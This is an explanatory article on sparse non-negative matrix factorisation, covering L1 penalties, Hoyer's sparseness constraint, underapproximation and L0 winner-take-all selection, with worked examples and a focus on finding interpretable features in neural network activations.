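# Sparse non-negative matrix factorisation and its use in analysing neural network activations

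## What is non-negative matrix factorisation, and why apply it to neural activations?

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates a table of non-negative numbers by the product of two smaller non-negative tables. One holds a set of recurring patterns, and the other records how much of each pattern goes into each column of the data. Since no entry is negative, the patterns can only be added together, never subtracted. Analysts have applied NMF to photographs, word counts, environmental measurements and gene activity. More recently, researchers have applied it to the activations of artificial neural networks, in the hope that the patterns will correspond to things a person can name.

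"Neural" here refers to artificial networks, but neuroscientists use much the same tools on living brains. Friedrich (2019), in *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, describes an application to calcium imaging, in which a microscope films neurons that light up when active. NMF splits the film into each neuron's outline and its activity over time.

### The trouble with single neurons

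A layer of a network turns each input into a list of numbers, often thousands long, in which each number is the activation of one neuron. A researcher who wants to know what the layer represents about an input has to interpret that list, and the easiest case would be a neuron with a single meaning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, gives the example of a neuron that is strongly active whenever the current word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise. If raising or lowering its activation by hand also shifts the model's output towards or away from blue things, it is fair to call it the neuron for blue.

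Many neurons respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to us. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network encodes more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share them. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis for large language models. They cite a 2024 finding by Lecomte and colleagues that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

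Neurons are hard to interpret one at a time, and much of the field now studies patterns over many neurons instead. Here, a feature is such a pattern, represented as a list that gives each neuron a weight. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a feature's activity must predict the presence of a concept, and changing that activity must change how the model behaves with respect to the concept. A factorisation by itself supplies only candidates, and further experiments must test whether they meet this stricter definition.

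For language models there is a more specific reason to look at groups of neurons. These models are mostly transformers, which process text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token has a running vector, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. An MLP layer is the part of a transformer block that computes neuron activations from this vector and adds a weighted sum of output vectors back to it:

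output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_d v_d

Here d is the number of neurons in the layer, aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, and vᵢ is the output vector the model learned for that neuron. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, start from this sum. If every neuron contributes its own vector, neurons active together contribute a characteristic mixture of vectors, and that mixture may carry the concept. They assume that inputs expressing similar concepts activate similar neurons.

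The neurons of an MLP layer are also more natural coordinates than the entries of the residual stream. The layer applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes the individual neurons meaningful axes. No operation in the residual stream singles out one coordinate from the rest, so describing it in terms of "a few coordinates" would be rather arbitrary.

The best-known tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild activations from a few active features out of a large learned set. NMF searches for similar patterns by factorising a table of activations directly, without training a second network.

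### The factorisation

Suppose a researcher runs n inputs through a network and records d neurons. An input may be a patch of an image or a token of text. The recorded numbers form the activation matrix X, with one row per neuron and one column per input. NMF looks for two non-negative matrices such that

X ≈ WH

The basis matrix W has d rows and k columns, and each column is one feature. The coefficient matrix H has k rows and n columns, and its entry H_aj measures how strongly feature a is present in input j. The number of features, k, is the rank of the factorisation, and the researcher chooses it in advance. The formula approximates the activations for input j as H_1j times the first feature, plus H_2j times the second, and so on up to the k-th.

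To say what counts as a good approximation, one needs a measure of error. Hoyer, in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, calls the squared error perhaps the most widely used:

minimise ‖X − WH‖² = Σᵢⱼ (Xᵢⱼ − (WH)ᵢⱼ)², subject to W ≥ 0 and H ≥ 0

The error is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries of the real and rebuilt tables. The condition "≥ 0" applies to each entry separately.

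In practice k is much smaller than d or n. A table of 10,000 neurons by 100,000 tokens has a billion entries, but with k = 100, W and H together have only 11 million. With so few features, the fit can be good only if they capture structure that recurs across the data.

A small example shows how the pieces fit together. It has three neurons, two features and three inputs. The basis matrix W is:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
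|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 1 |

The coefficient matrix H is:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Feature 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Multiplying them gives the activation matrix X:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Suppose feature 1 stands for French text and feature 2 for computer code. Input 1 is then French, input 2 is code, and input 3 is a mix of both, perhaps a program with French comments. Neuron 2 belongs to both features, so it is polysemantic. Someone who looked only at neuron 2 would see the value 2 for both input 1 and input 3, and could not tell that only input 3 contains code. The columns of H distinguish the two inputs, with (2, 0) for input 1 and (1, 1) for input 3.

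In practice, only X is known, and the algorithm has to find W and H. The solution is never unique, because doubling a column of W and halving the matching row of H leaves their product unchanged, as does reordering the features.

The definition also requires X to be non-negative. Neurons with a ReLU activation function meet this requirement because ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Many current language models have negative activations, which is why Barez and colleagues consider classical NMF unsuitable for network activations. Most work on such models uses semi-NMF, which allows negative entries in X and W and keeps only H non-negative.

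### How the algorithm finds W and H

Finding the best W and H together is NP-hard in general, as Gillis (2014), in a survey also called *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, notes, which means that nobody knows a fast method that solves every case. Practical algorithms start from a guess and improve it, usually adjusting one matrix while they hold the other fixed. The simplest well-known scheme comes from Lee and Seung, in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, a conference paper of 2000. It alternates between two updates:

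H_aj ← H_aj × (WᵀX)_aj / (WᵀWH)_aj

W_ia ← W_ia × (XHᵀ)_ia / (WHHᵀ)_ia

The superscript T means that the rows and columns of a matrix are swapped. In the update for H, the numerator measures how well the pattern of feature a matches the real activations for input j, and the denominator measures how well it matches their current reconstruction. If the reconstruction contains too little of the pattern, the ratio is above one and the coefficient grows, while too much of the pattern makes it shrink. When WH equals X exactly, every ratio with a non-zero denominator is one and the values stay the same. The update for W works the same way, with the roles of W and H swapped.

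These updates keep the entries non-negative because they multiply each entry by a ratio whose numerator and denominator are both sums of products of non-negative numbers. Ordinary gradient descent instead adds to H_aj a step size times the difference (WᵀX)_aj − (WᵀWH)_aj, and a large negative difference can push the entry below zero. Lee and Seung gave each entry its own step size, H_aj / (WᵀWH)_aj, which turns the addition into the multiplication above.

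Input 1 of the example, with activations (2, 2, 0), illustrates the update. With W fixed at its true value and an initial guess of 1 for both feature coefficients, the numerators are 4 and 2, and the denominators are both 3. One update therefore moves the coefficients from (1, 1) to about (1.33, 0.67), and a second moves them to (1.6, 0.5), approaching the correct answer of (2, 0). The second coefficient shrinks with every update but never reaches zero, because it is always multiplied by a positive ratio. An entry that is exactly zero stays zero.

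Lee and Seung proved that neither update ever increases the error, but their proof doesn't show how good the final factorisation is. Cho's (2025) supplementary guide to the proofs, *Lee and Seung (2000)'s Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, describes the updates as actively used for reducing the dimensionality of data.

### Where the method came from

NMF began in environmental science as positive matrix factorisation, which Paatero and Tapper published in 1994 as an alternative to principal component analysis (PCA). PCA describes data using perpendicular directions that capture as much of the variation as possible. It places no restriction on signs, so it can give a pollution source a negative contribution, which makes no physical sense. According to a guide hosted by the EPA (2021), the US environmental regulator, PCA also in effect rescales whole rows or columns of the data,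 which distorts the analysis. Paatero and Tapper showed that it is best to scale each data point individually, so that precise measurements count for more than uncertain ones, and that conventional factor analysis could not reproduce a table scaled in that way. Paatero (1997) summarises their method as weighted least squares with a non-negativity constraint. Paatero and Tapper reported that it usually fitted the data better than the customary analysis did.

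Lee and Seung (1999) made the method widely known with a short paper in *Nature*, *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization*. They arranged 2,429 photographs of faces, each 19 by 19 pixels, in a matrix with one row per pixel and one column per face. They factorised it in three ways, with 49 basis images each time. PCA produced "eigenfaces", some of which look like distorted whole faces. Vector quantisation, which represents every face by a single basis image, produced a set of typical whole faces. NMF produced localised facial parts, including several versions of mouths and noses, which add up to a face.

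The paper's second experiment is closer to the problem of polysemantic neurons. Lee and Seung counted how often each of 15,276 words occurred in each of 30,991 encyclopaedia articles and factorised the table with k = 200. The features were groups of related words. The word "lead" appeared prominently in two of them, once alongside "metal", "copper" and "steel", and once alongside "person", "rules" and "law". NMF separated these two meanings based only on which words occur together. A word with two meanings is one row of the table that contributes to two features, as neuron 2 does in the example above.

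Biologists soon took up the method for tables of genes by tissue samples, which have the same form as tables of neurons by inputs. Devarajan's (2008) review of this work, *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, goes through a leukaemia dataset with 5,000 gene measurements for each of 38 bone marrow samples. With k = 2, the rows of H clearly separated the two main types of leukaemia in the data. The two columns of W had large weights for only 53 and 77 genes.

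### Why zeros appear, and why they may not

In all three cases the factors were largely sparse, meaning that most of their entries were zero or close to it. Sparsity makes features much easier to interpret, because a person can inspect a feature that involves twenty neurons but can hardly inspect one that involves ten thousand. The objective contains no term that rewards zeros, so the sparsity must come from the sign constraint.

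The reason is that non-negative contributions cannot cancel. If negative entries are permitted, the table X of the example has other exact factorisations. One of them has a W with rows (1, 1), (2, 0) and (1, −1), and an H with rows (1, 1.5, 1) and (1, −1.5, 0). Both features include neuron 1 and have non-zero coefficients for input 2, yet neuron 1 is silent on input 2 because the two contributions are 1.5 and −1.5. Anyone interpreting either feature on its own would be misled about what neuron 1 does. A sum of non-negative terms is zero only if every term is zero, so with non-negative factors each feature must have a zero entry for neuron 1 or a zero coefficient for input 2.

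Something similar holds when the fit is only approximate. For a new input with activations (2, 1, 0) and the same W as in the example, ordinary least squares would use 5/3 of feature 1 and subtract 1/3 of feature 2. Under the non-negativity constraint, the best choice is 1.5 of feature 1 and none of feature 2. The non-negative mixtures of the features form a cone. The online notes *Nonnegative regressions* point out that if an input lies outside the cone, its best approximation lies on one of the cone's faces, and features not on that face can then have a coefficient of zero.

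The first argument applies only when the data contain zeros, and the second only when inputs fall outside the cone. An input well inside the cone may use every feature. Any W and H with strictly positive entries fit their own product perfectly, so an exact factorisation need not contain any zeros. Gillis fairly describes NMF as a tool that automatically extracts sparse and meaningful features, but this is only what tends to happen on suitable data. Hoyer is more cautious, describing the sparseness as "somewhat of a side-effect rather than a goal" and saying that the user cannot control how much of it there is.

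The standard counterexample comes from face images. Hoyer first repeated the 1999 experiment on the same database, CBCL, and again obtained facial parts. He then ran plain NMF on the ORL database and got patterns that covered the whole face, which confirmed an earlier group's finding. That group attributed the difference mainly to alignment, because Lee and Seung's faces had been lined up by hand and the ORL faces are less well aligned. Each row of the table is a fixed pixel position, so if the nose is in a different place in every photograph, no fixed group of pixels is active together whenever there is a nose. Plain NMF also gave disappointing results on small patches of natural scenes, which it described with round blobs rather than the oriented edges that image researchers would expect.

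A neuron keeps the same row whatever the input, so networks do not have the alignment problem in its literal form. But whether a concept activates the same compact group of neurons each time has to be tested, and plain NMF is a poor test. If it returns features spread over thousands of neurons, the network may really spread its concepts that widely, or a much more compact description might have fitted almost as well. To find out, a researcher has to be able to require sparse factors and measure how much worse the fit becomes. Hoyer made the degree of sparseness an explicit constraint, and with it he recovered facial parts from the ORL images too.

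## How do penalties and norms make the factors sparse?

Either factor can be sparse. If the columns of W are sparse, each feature involves few neurons, so a researcher can list them and study each one. If H is sparse, each input uses few features, so a researcher can describe the input by naming them. One factor can be sparse without the other. For example, a feature for French text might involve three neurons and be present in half of all inputs, or involve 3,000 neurons and be present in only ten inputs.

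Hoyer lets the user choose whether to make W, H or both sparse. In his example, a doctor with a table of symptoms (rows) by patients (columns) might assume that most diseases are rare, which calls for a sparse H. She would leave W unconstrained because one disease can cause many symptoms. For a collection of images, he suggests making both sparse, because an object appears in few images and covers a small part of each. The mathematics is the same whichever factor is made sparse, since swapping the rows and columns of X swaps the roles of W and H.

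Hoyer's constraint on H applies to its rows, so it controls how many inputs each feature helps to reconstruct. It limits the number of features per input only on average. If every row of H is 90 per cent zeros, the average column is too, but an unusual input could still use every feature.

The choice also changes the features. On the CBCL faces, Hoyer got facial parts when he required a sparseness of 0.8 in W, on a scale from 0 to 1 explained below. When he instead required 0.8 in H and left W unconstrained, he got whole faces, much like those from vector quantisation. If only a few features can contribute to each face, each has to cover more of it, so a sparse H tends to make W denser. *Robust Object Recognition under Partial Occlusions Using NMF* (Soukup and Bajla, 2008) describes the same trade-off geometrically, with features becoming closer to perpendicular as W gets sparser or H gets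 less sparse. Two non-negative features are perpendicular when they have no neurons in common.

A sparse H can still be the right choice. Plain NMF had given only round blobs on natural-scene patches, but Hoyer obtained oriented edges and lines from the same patches by requiring a sparseness of 0.85 in H, with no sparseness constraint on W.

### The L1 penalty

The simplest way to get more zeros is to charge for every non-zero entry in proportion to its size. In 2002 Hoyer, in *Non-negative sparse coding*, added such a charge on H to the squared error:

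minimise ½‖X − WH‖² + λ Σ H_aj, subject to W ≥ 0 and H ≥ 0

The L1 norm of a list of numbers is the sum of their absolute values, which for non-negative numbers is just their sum. The user chooses λ, the weight given to the L1 norm of the coefficients relative to the error in the fit.

For a single coefficient h, with everything else fixed and a feature of length 1, the error is ½(h − c)² plus a constant, where c is the value that minimises the error. Adding the L1 penalty λh moves the minimum to c − λ. If c is smaller than λ, this is negative, so the best permitted value is zero. Non-negativity alone sets h to zero when c is negative, and the penalty raises this threshold from 0 to λ. A squared penalty, ½λh², does not raise the threshold, because it moves the minimum to c/(1 + λ), which is still positive whenever c is positive.

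Take the W of the earlier example, with features (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and a new input with activations (2, 2.5, 0.5). Coefficients of 2 and 0.5 reproduce it exactly. With λ = 1.5, the best coefficients are 1.5 and 0. The weak feature has disappeared, and the strong one has lost a quarter of its size. (Both fall by 0.5 and not by 1.5 because the features overlap and are longer than 1.)

The penalty requires only a small change to Lee and Seung's update for H:

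H_aj ← H_aj × (WᵀX)_aj / ((WᵀWH)_aj + λ)

The extra λ in the denominator makes every ratio smaller. If both coefficients in the example start at 1, the plain update moves them to 1.5 and 1, and the penalised update moves them to 1 and 0.67. Hoyer proved that, with W fixed, the new update never raises the penalised objective. Like Lee and Seung, he constructed a simpler quadratic function that equals the objective at the current coefficients and is nowhere below it. The update moves to the minimum of this function, where the objective cannot be higher than before. The penalty only increases the quadratic's curvature, so Lee and Seung's argument still works.

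Like the plain update, this one never gives an exact zero, so users have to round small entries to zero. For example, *Using Underapproximations for Sparse Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis and Glineur, 2009) counts an entry as zero if it is below 0.1 per cent of the largest entry in its column.

Hoyer tested the penalty on artificial images of 3 by 3 pixels, for which he knew the true features. The ten features were the six horizontal and vertical bars and four double bars, each made of two neighbouring bars. He scaled each feature to length 1 and mixed them with sparse random coefficients. With k = 10, the penalised method found all ten. Plain NMF found the six single bars with k = 6, but with k = 10 it did not even get all the single bars right.

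Plain NMF fails here because a double bar is the sum of two single bars, so six single-bar features reproduce every image perfectly and adding double-bar features cannot reduce the error. The penalty favours separate features for the double bars. A single-bar feature scaled to length 1 has three pixels of value 1/√3, so it needs a coefficient of √3, about 1.73, to reach a brightness of 1. The coefficients for two single bars therefore sum to about 3.46, while one double-bar feature of length 1 needs a coefficient of only √6, about 2.45. In neural activations, the equivalent of a double bar would be a group of neurons whose activity smaller groups could also explain, but with a larger penalty.

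### The scaling loophole

The penalised objective, as written above, has no best solution. Multiplying every entry of W by 10 and dividing every entry of H by 10 leaves the fit unchanged but reduces the penalty to a tenth, so any solution with a positive penalty can be improved by rescaling. Repeated rescaling makes the entries of W large and those of H tiny, but it doesn't produce any more zeros.

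The usual remedy is to fix the size of each column of W, for example at length 1. The columns then describe only the shape of each feature, and H holds all the information about strength. But this makes W harder to update. Hoyer found no multiplicative rule that kept the column lengths fixed and was sure to lower the objective, so he took a small gradient step, set negative entries to zero and rescaled each column to length 1.

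One way to keep the columns of W at length 1 is to rescale them after each ordinary update and scale up the rows of H to compensate. Le Roux, Weninger and Hershey (2015), in *Sparse NMF*, showed that this can raise the objective, because scaling up H increases the penalty. In their experiment with 1,000 features of speech recordings, the objective began to rise after a few iterations. They preferred to write the normalised columns into the objective itself, so that the update for W accounts for the normalisation. This version separated speech from noise significantly better than the rescaling method, and also beat a method that used randomly chosen pieces of the training data as features. Eggert and Körner (2004), in *Sparse coding and NMF*, had earlier derived a multiplicative algorithm with built-in normalisation for the squared error. They reported that it was about as efficient as plain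 NMF and gave sensible solutions even for overcomplete representations, which have more features than the data have dimensions.

Even then, the update for W in these methods is a heuristic that can occasionally raise the cost. Marmin, Goulart and Févotte (2022), in *Majorization-minimization for Sparse Nonnegative Matrix Factorization with the β-divergence*, removed this problem by changing the penalty. The β-divergence is a family of error measures that includes the squared error (β = 2) and measures better suited to counts or sound. Their penalty multiplies each coefficient by the sum of the entries in the matching column of W:

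α Σ_a (Σᵢ W_ia)(Σⱼ H_aj)

Multiplying W by 10 and dividing H by 10 now leaves the penalty unchanged, which closes the loophole without any constraint on W. The algorithm can ignore normalisation while it runs and rescale once at the end, so that every column of W sums to 1. They proved that the result solves the constrained problem whenever the unnormalised factors solve the new one. For the squared error the updates are:

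H_aj ← H_aj × (WᵀX)_aj / (Wᵀ(WH + α))_aj

W_ia ← W_ia × (XHᵀ)_ia / ((WH + α)Hᵀ)_ia

Here WH + α means that α is added to every entry of WH. The method is named after the type of proof described above. It builds a function that lies on or above the objective (majorisation) and moves to that function's lowest point (minimisation), so neither update can raise the objective. On 400 face photographs with ten features, the method took 11 seconds on average, while the heuristic took 103 and reached solutions of similar quality. On a table of song plays with over 12,000 columns, the method took 70 seconds and the heuristic took 118. A third method, which enforces the constraint with Lagrange multipliers, was slightly faster on the song data, at 61 seconds, but its updates exist only for some values of β.

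Fixing the sum of each column has a different effect from fixing its length. Marmin and colleagues expand their penalty into a sum of all the products W_ia H_aj and conclude that it encourages sparsity in both factors. That sum is also the total of all the entries of WH, so the penalty is the same for any two factorisations with the same product. In the bars example, the total penalty would be 6 for either two single bars whose pixels sum to 1 or one double bar, so there would be no reason to find double bars. For the squared error, completing the square shows that the problem is equivalent to subtracting α from every entry of X and then looking for non-negative factors. Activations below α become negative, and the best non-negative approximation to a negative number is zero. The penalty therefore encourages zeros where activations are weak, but it doesn't favour short descriptions.

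Kim and Park (2007), in *Sparse non-negative matrix factorizations via alternating non-negativity-constrained least squares for microarray data*, chose a softer remedy, which is to penalise large entries in W as well. Their objective, as given in *The non-negative matrix factorization toolbox for biological data mining*, is:

½‖X − WH‖² + (η/2)‖W‖² + (λ/2) Σⱼ (Σ_a H_aj)²

Multiplying W by 10 now multiplies the second term by 100, so the scale settles where the two penalties balance. The last term squares the L1 norm of each column of H. It equals the squared error on one extra row, in which X is zero and every entry of W is √λ, so an ordinary solver for non-negative least squares can update H without special treatment of the penalty. However, the columns of W end up with different lengths, so a coefficient of 2 can represent a larger contribution from one feature than from another.

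### Setting the degree of sparseness

With any of these penalties the user has to find λ by trial and error, because nothing in its value says how sparse the result will be. In his 2004 method Hoyer made the degree of sparseness itself the setting. For a list of n numbers, he defined:

sparseness = (√n − L1/L2) / (√n − 1)

L1 is the sum of the absolute values, and L2 is the square root of the sum of squares. For (3, 4, 0, 0), L1 is 7, L2 is 5 and √n is 2, so the sparseness is (2 − 1.4)/(2 − 1) = 0.6. The measure is 1 if only one entry is non-zero and 0 if all entries are equally large. Multiplying the list by 10 multiplies both norms by 10 and leaves their ratio unchanged, so rescaling can't increase the sparseness.

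The user chooses a sparseness value for the columns of W, the rows of H or both, and the algorithm minimises the squared error among factors that have exactly this sparseness. To update a constrained W, it takes a small gradient step and then replaces each column with the nearest non-negative vector that has the same L2 norm and the L1 norm needed for the chosen sparseness. It updates an unconstrained factor with the usual multiplicative rule.

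The main step of the method is the replacement, called a projection. Suppose a column is (4, 2, 2, 1) after the gradient step. Its L2 norm is 5 and its L1 norm is 9, so its sparseness is 0.2. To reach a sparseness of 0.6 with the L2 norm kept at 5, the L1 norm has to be 7.

1. Add the same amount to every entry so that the sum is right. Here this means subtracting 0.5, which gives (3.5, 1.5, 1.5, 0.5).
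2. Keep the sum fixed and move along the straight line through this point and the point where all entries are equal, (1.75, 1.75, 1.75, 1.75), until the length is 5. This requires solving a quadratic equation and gives about (4.62, 1.34, 1.34, −0.30).
3. If no entry is negative, stop. Otherwise set the negative entries to zero and keep them there. Subtract the same amount from each of the others to restore the sum, which gives (4.52, 1.24, 1.24, 0).
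4. Repeat from step 2 with the remaining entries. The second pass gives (4.74, 1.13, 1.13, 0), which has no negative entries, so the projection is complete.

Each pass either finishes the algorithm or sets at least one more entry to zero, so a list of n numbers could take up to n passes. In Hoyer's tests, on lists of up to 10,000 numbers, the algorithm never took more than ten passes.

Hoyer tried the method on the ORL faces with the sparseness of W set to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.75. As the setting rose, the features changed from patterns covering the whole face to local parts, and he noted that the result was not very sensitive to the exact level. The evidence is a set of pictures judged by eye, and he gave no figures for how much worse the fit became. The constraint does not always produce parts. On the CBCL faces, a setting of 0.2 gave global patterns where plain NMF had found parts.

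Hoyer's algorithm is slow on large tables. *Block Coordinate Descent for Sparse NMF* (Potluru, Plis and colleagues, 2013) speeds it up by updating one column of W at a time. If the other columns are fixed and this one has length 1, the best choice is the permitted column that lines up most closely with a list of numbers computed from what the other features leave unexplained. Larger numbers in that list call for larger entries in the column, so the solver sorts the list and then works out how many of the top positions to keep. For m neurons this takes time proportional to m log m, compared with m² in the worst case for Hoyer's projection. On the ORL faces with 25 features, the method was about ten times as fast as Hoyer's, with the clearest gains at high sparseness. Most of the speed-up came from updating the columns in turn, so that each update could use the results of the previous ones.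 Putting Hoyer's projection back in made little difference. Potluru and colleagues also followed Heiler and Schnörr in giving a feature a permitted range of sparseness instead of a single value. In one run they kept about half of the facial features between 0.2 and 0.4 and fixed the rest at 0.7, which produced a mixture of global and local patterns.

### Sparsity from underapproximation

Gillis and Glineur get zeros without a sparsity penalty or a sparseness setting by requiring that no entry of WH exceed the matching entry of X. If a neuron outputs zero on an input, the reconstruction must also be zero there, and since non-negative terms cannot cancel, this forces zeros in the factors. Plain NMF forces these zeros only when the fit is exact. Gillis and Glineur proved that, for each feature, the share of zeros in its column of W plus the share in its row of H is at least the share of zeros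 in X. In a ReLU layer where 90 per cent of activations are zero, the two shares must therefore add up to at least 90 per cent, though the theorem does not determine which factor gets the zeros. If X has no zeros, the theorem does not guarantee any in the factors. Finding the best underapproximation is NP-hard even for a single feature, so their algorithm computes an approximate one. It gives each entry of X its own penalty, which it raises where WH exceeds X and lowers where WH is below X.

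They tested this on 256 drawings of a swimmer with four limbs, each of which can be in four positions. Underapproximation isolated single limbs, while plain NMF and the L1 penalty produced mixtures. On the CBCL faces they compared the methods with 49 features each, adjusting the L1 penalty and Hoyer's constraint to roughly match the sparsity of the underapproximation. The error here is the length of X − WH as a percentage of the length of X:

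| Method | Zeros in W | Error | Error after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain NMF | 56% | 8.12% | 8.11% |
| L1 penalty | 74% | 8.68% | 8.44% |
| Hoyer's constraint | 69% | 9.33% | 8.78% |
| Underapproximation | 74% | 12.45% | 8.76% |

For the last column, Gillis and Glineur kept all the zeros in place and adjusted the other entries to fit the data as well as possible. Underapproximation benefits most, since it had been forced to stay below the data. The L1 row also helps to show how much worse the fit gets when the factors are sparser, a question that plain NMF left open. On these faces, raising the share of zeros in W from 56 to 74 per cent added about half a percentage point to the error.

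### What norms cannot control

Refitting improves the L1 result because the penalty shrinks the entries it keeps as well as removing weak ones. In the example with activations (2, 2.5, 0.5), the penalty removed feature 2 and left feature 1 with a coefficient of 1.5, giving a squared error of 1.5. Refitting feature 1 alone raises its coefficient to 2.25 and reduces the squared error to 0.375. On the swimmer drawings, refitting the L1 solution cut the error from 50.5 to 42.0 per cent, close to the 40.4 per cent of plain NMF, so most of the extra error came from shrinkage. For network activations, this would mean that H understates how strongly a feature is present.

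Marmin and colleagues also tried a penalty on log(H_aj + ε), with ε = 0.01, which is about a hundred times as steep for a coefficient close to zero as for a coefficient of 1. For the same effect on small coefficients, it therefore shrinks large ones less, but it still shrinks them.

None of these methods can set the number of non-zero entries. With an L1 penalty, Gillis and Glineur had to raise or lower the penalty by 5 per cent after each iteration until the share of zeros came close to their target. Hoyer's measure is easier to set, but it depends on how unequal the entries are as well as on how many are zero. The result of the projection above, (4.74, 1.13, 1.13, 0), has the same sparseness as (3, 4, 0, 0) with one more non-zero entry. The list (9, 1, 1, 1) has no zeros but has a higher sparseness than either, 0.69.

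A chosen sparseness sets a minimum number of non-zero entries, because a list must have at least (L1/L2)² of them. For a feature over 10,000 neurons with a sparseness of 0.9, the minimum is 119 neurons. The sparseness sets no maximum, so all 10,000 could have some weight. A researcher who wants features of exactly twenty neurons has to limit the number of non-zero entries (the L0 norm) directly. Potluru and colleagues avoided doing so because the resulting problem is NP-hard, and because methods that cut a dense solution down to a fixed number of entries can get stuck in poor solutions.

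## How does winner-take-all selection fix the number of non-zero entries?

An L0 constraint sets a limit, L, on the number of non-zero entries in a vector. With L = 20, a feature over 10,000 neurons involves at most 20 of them, whatever their weights. Many researchers call this count a pseudo-norm, because doubling a vector doubles any true norm but leaves the count unchanged.

Winner-take-all selection is the simplest way to meet the limit. It keeps the L largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The name comes from research on neural networks, and the rule was inspired by competition between biological neurons. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) cites papers from 1988 on networks in which only one neuron, or a fixed number of neurons, can be active at once.

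### Keeping the largest entries is a projection

Hoyer's method replaces a column with the nearest one that has the chosen sparseness. Winner-take-all selection does the same for the L0 constraint, and the proof is short. Let v be a non-negative vector and u a vector that may be non-zero only at the L positions in a set S. The squared distance between them is:

‖v − u‖² = Σ_{i in S} (vᵢ − uᵢ)² + Σ_{i not in S} vᵢ²

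Copying v at the positions in S makes the first sum zero. This leaves the sum of the squares of the omitted entries, which is smallest when those are the smallest entries of v. If v has negative entries but u must be non-negative, the negative entries become zero before the selection.

For the column (4, 2, 2, 1) and L = 3, the closest vector is (4, 2, 2, 0). Hoyer's projection of the same column also had three non-zero entries, but it changed all three, giving (4.74, 1.13, 1.13, 0). *Robust Principal Component Analysis via ℓ0 Alternating Minimization* (2026), which separates a table into a simple pattern and a few large exceptions, uses selection by size because it keeps the remaining entries at their original sizes and so avoids the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes.

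The vector closest to v with L non-zero entries does not always fit the data best. Suppose there are three features over five neurons, (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1, 1), and an input with activations (2, 4, 2, 2.5, 2.5). Coefficients of 2, 2 and 2.5 reproduce the input exactly. With L = 1, selection keeps feature 3, which has the largest coefficient, and leaves a squared error of 24. Feature 1 alone, with its coefficient refitted to 3, leaves an error of 18.5, because it overlaps with feature 2 and the larger coefficient accounts for part of feature 2's contribution.

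### Where the entries compete

The most common competition for interpreting neurons is within a feature, that is, within a column of W. Suppose W is:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Neuron 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Neuron 4 | 5 | 3 |

With L = 2, the features become (8, 6, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 4, 3). Feature 1 loses its weight on neuron 4, even though that weight was larger than either weight kept in feature 2.

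Here selection also gives the best fit, provided only one column changes at a time. Let E be the part of X that the other features leave unexplained, w the column and h the matching row of H. Then

‖E − wh‖² = ‖h‖² ‖w − w\*‖² + constant, where w\* = Ehᵀ/‖h‖²

The error depends on w only through its distance from w\*, so the best column with L non-zero entries consists of the L largest positive entries of w\*. This no longer holds if an algorithm cuts all the columns to L entries at once, because when two features are often active together, removing a neuron from both adds more error than the sum of the errors from removing it from each one separately.

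Limiting the number of non-zero entries in each column of W does not restrict how many features a neuron can belong to. One could limit the rows instead, so that each neuron belongs to at most L features. With 10,000 neurons, 100 features and L = 2, a feature would have at most 200 neurons on average, though a single feature could have far more. Setting L = 1 would rule out polysemantic neurons, which is a strong assumption.

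The competition can also take place within an input, in a column of H, or across a whole matrix. Suppose three features have coefficients (6, 5, 4) for one input and (2, 1.5, 0.1) for another:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Sum of squares removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features per input | (6, 5, 0) | (2, 1.5, 0) | 16.01 |
| Four entries in total | (6, 5, 4) | (2, 0, 0) | 2.26 |

The shared budget allows every solution that the separate limits allow, so its best solution is never worse. However, strong inputs can use up the budget. If it were three entries, all three would go to input 1, and input 2 would have no description.

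Comparing coefficients by size is fair only if all the features have the same length, because rescaling a feature changes its coefficients. Wu, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Co-sparse Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, rank each coefficient by its square times the squared length of its feature. This product is the increase in error from setting that coefficient alone to zero, and rescaling the feature does not change it.

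Selection can also apply to whole features. *Automatic Model-Order Selection for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization via Column ℓ2,0 Regularization* (2026) keeps a feature only if its length reaches a threshold that depends on the penalty, so the selection also sets the rank.

### A limit on each feature

In their 2010 conference paper *Sparse Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Using ℓ0-Constraints*, Peharz, Stark and Pernkopf built two algorithms around selection. They acknowledged that the L1 norm has the advantage of being convex, so a solver working on one factor cannot get stuck in a poor solution. But fitting W and H together is non-convex either way, so methods based on L1 are approximate too.

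The algorithm that limits the columns of W, NMFℓ0-W, works as follows:

1. Fill H with random positive numbers.
2. Set every entry of W to 1 and apply Lee and Seung's update to W repeatedly, with H fixed.
3. In each column of W, keep the L largest entries and set the others to zero.
4. Update W and H in turn, repeatedly.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new H.

With H fixed, the error is convex in W, so step 2 comes close to the best W possible without a limit on non-zero entries. Step 4 then adapts both factors to the entries that the selection kept. Its updates multiply each entry by a ratio, so zeros stay zero. Peharz and colleagues call this property sparseness maintenance.

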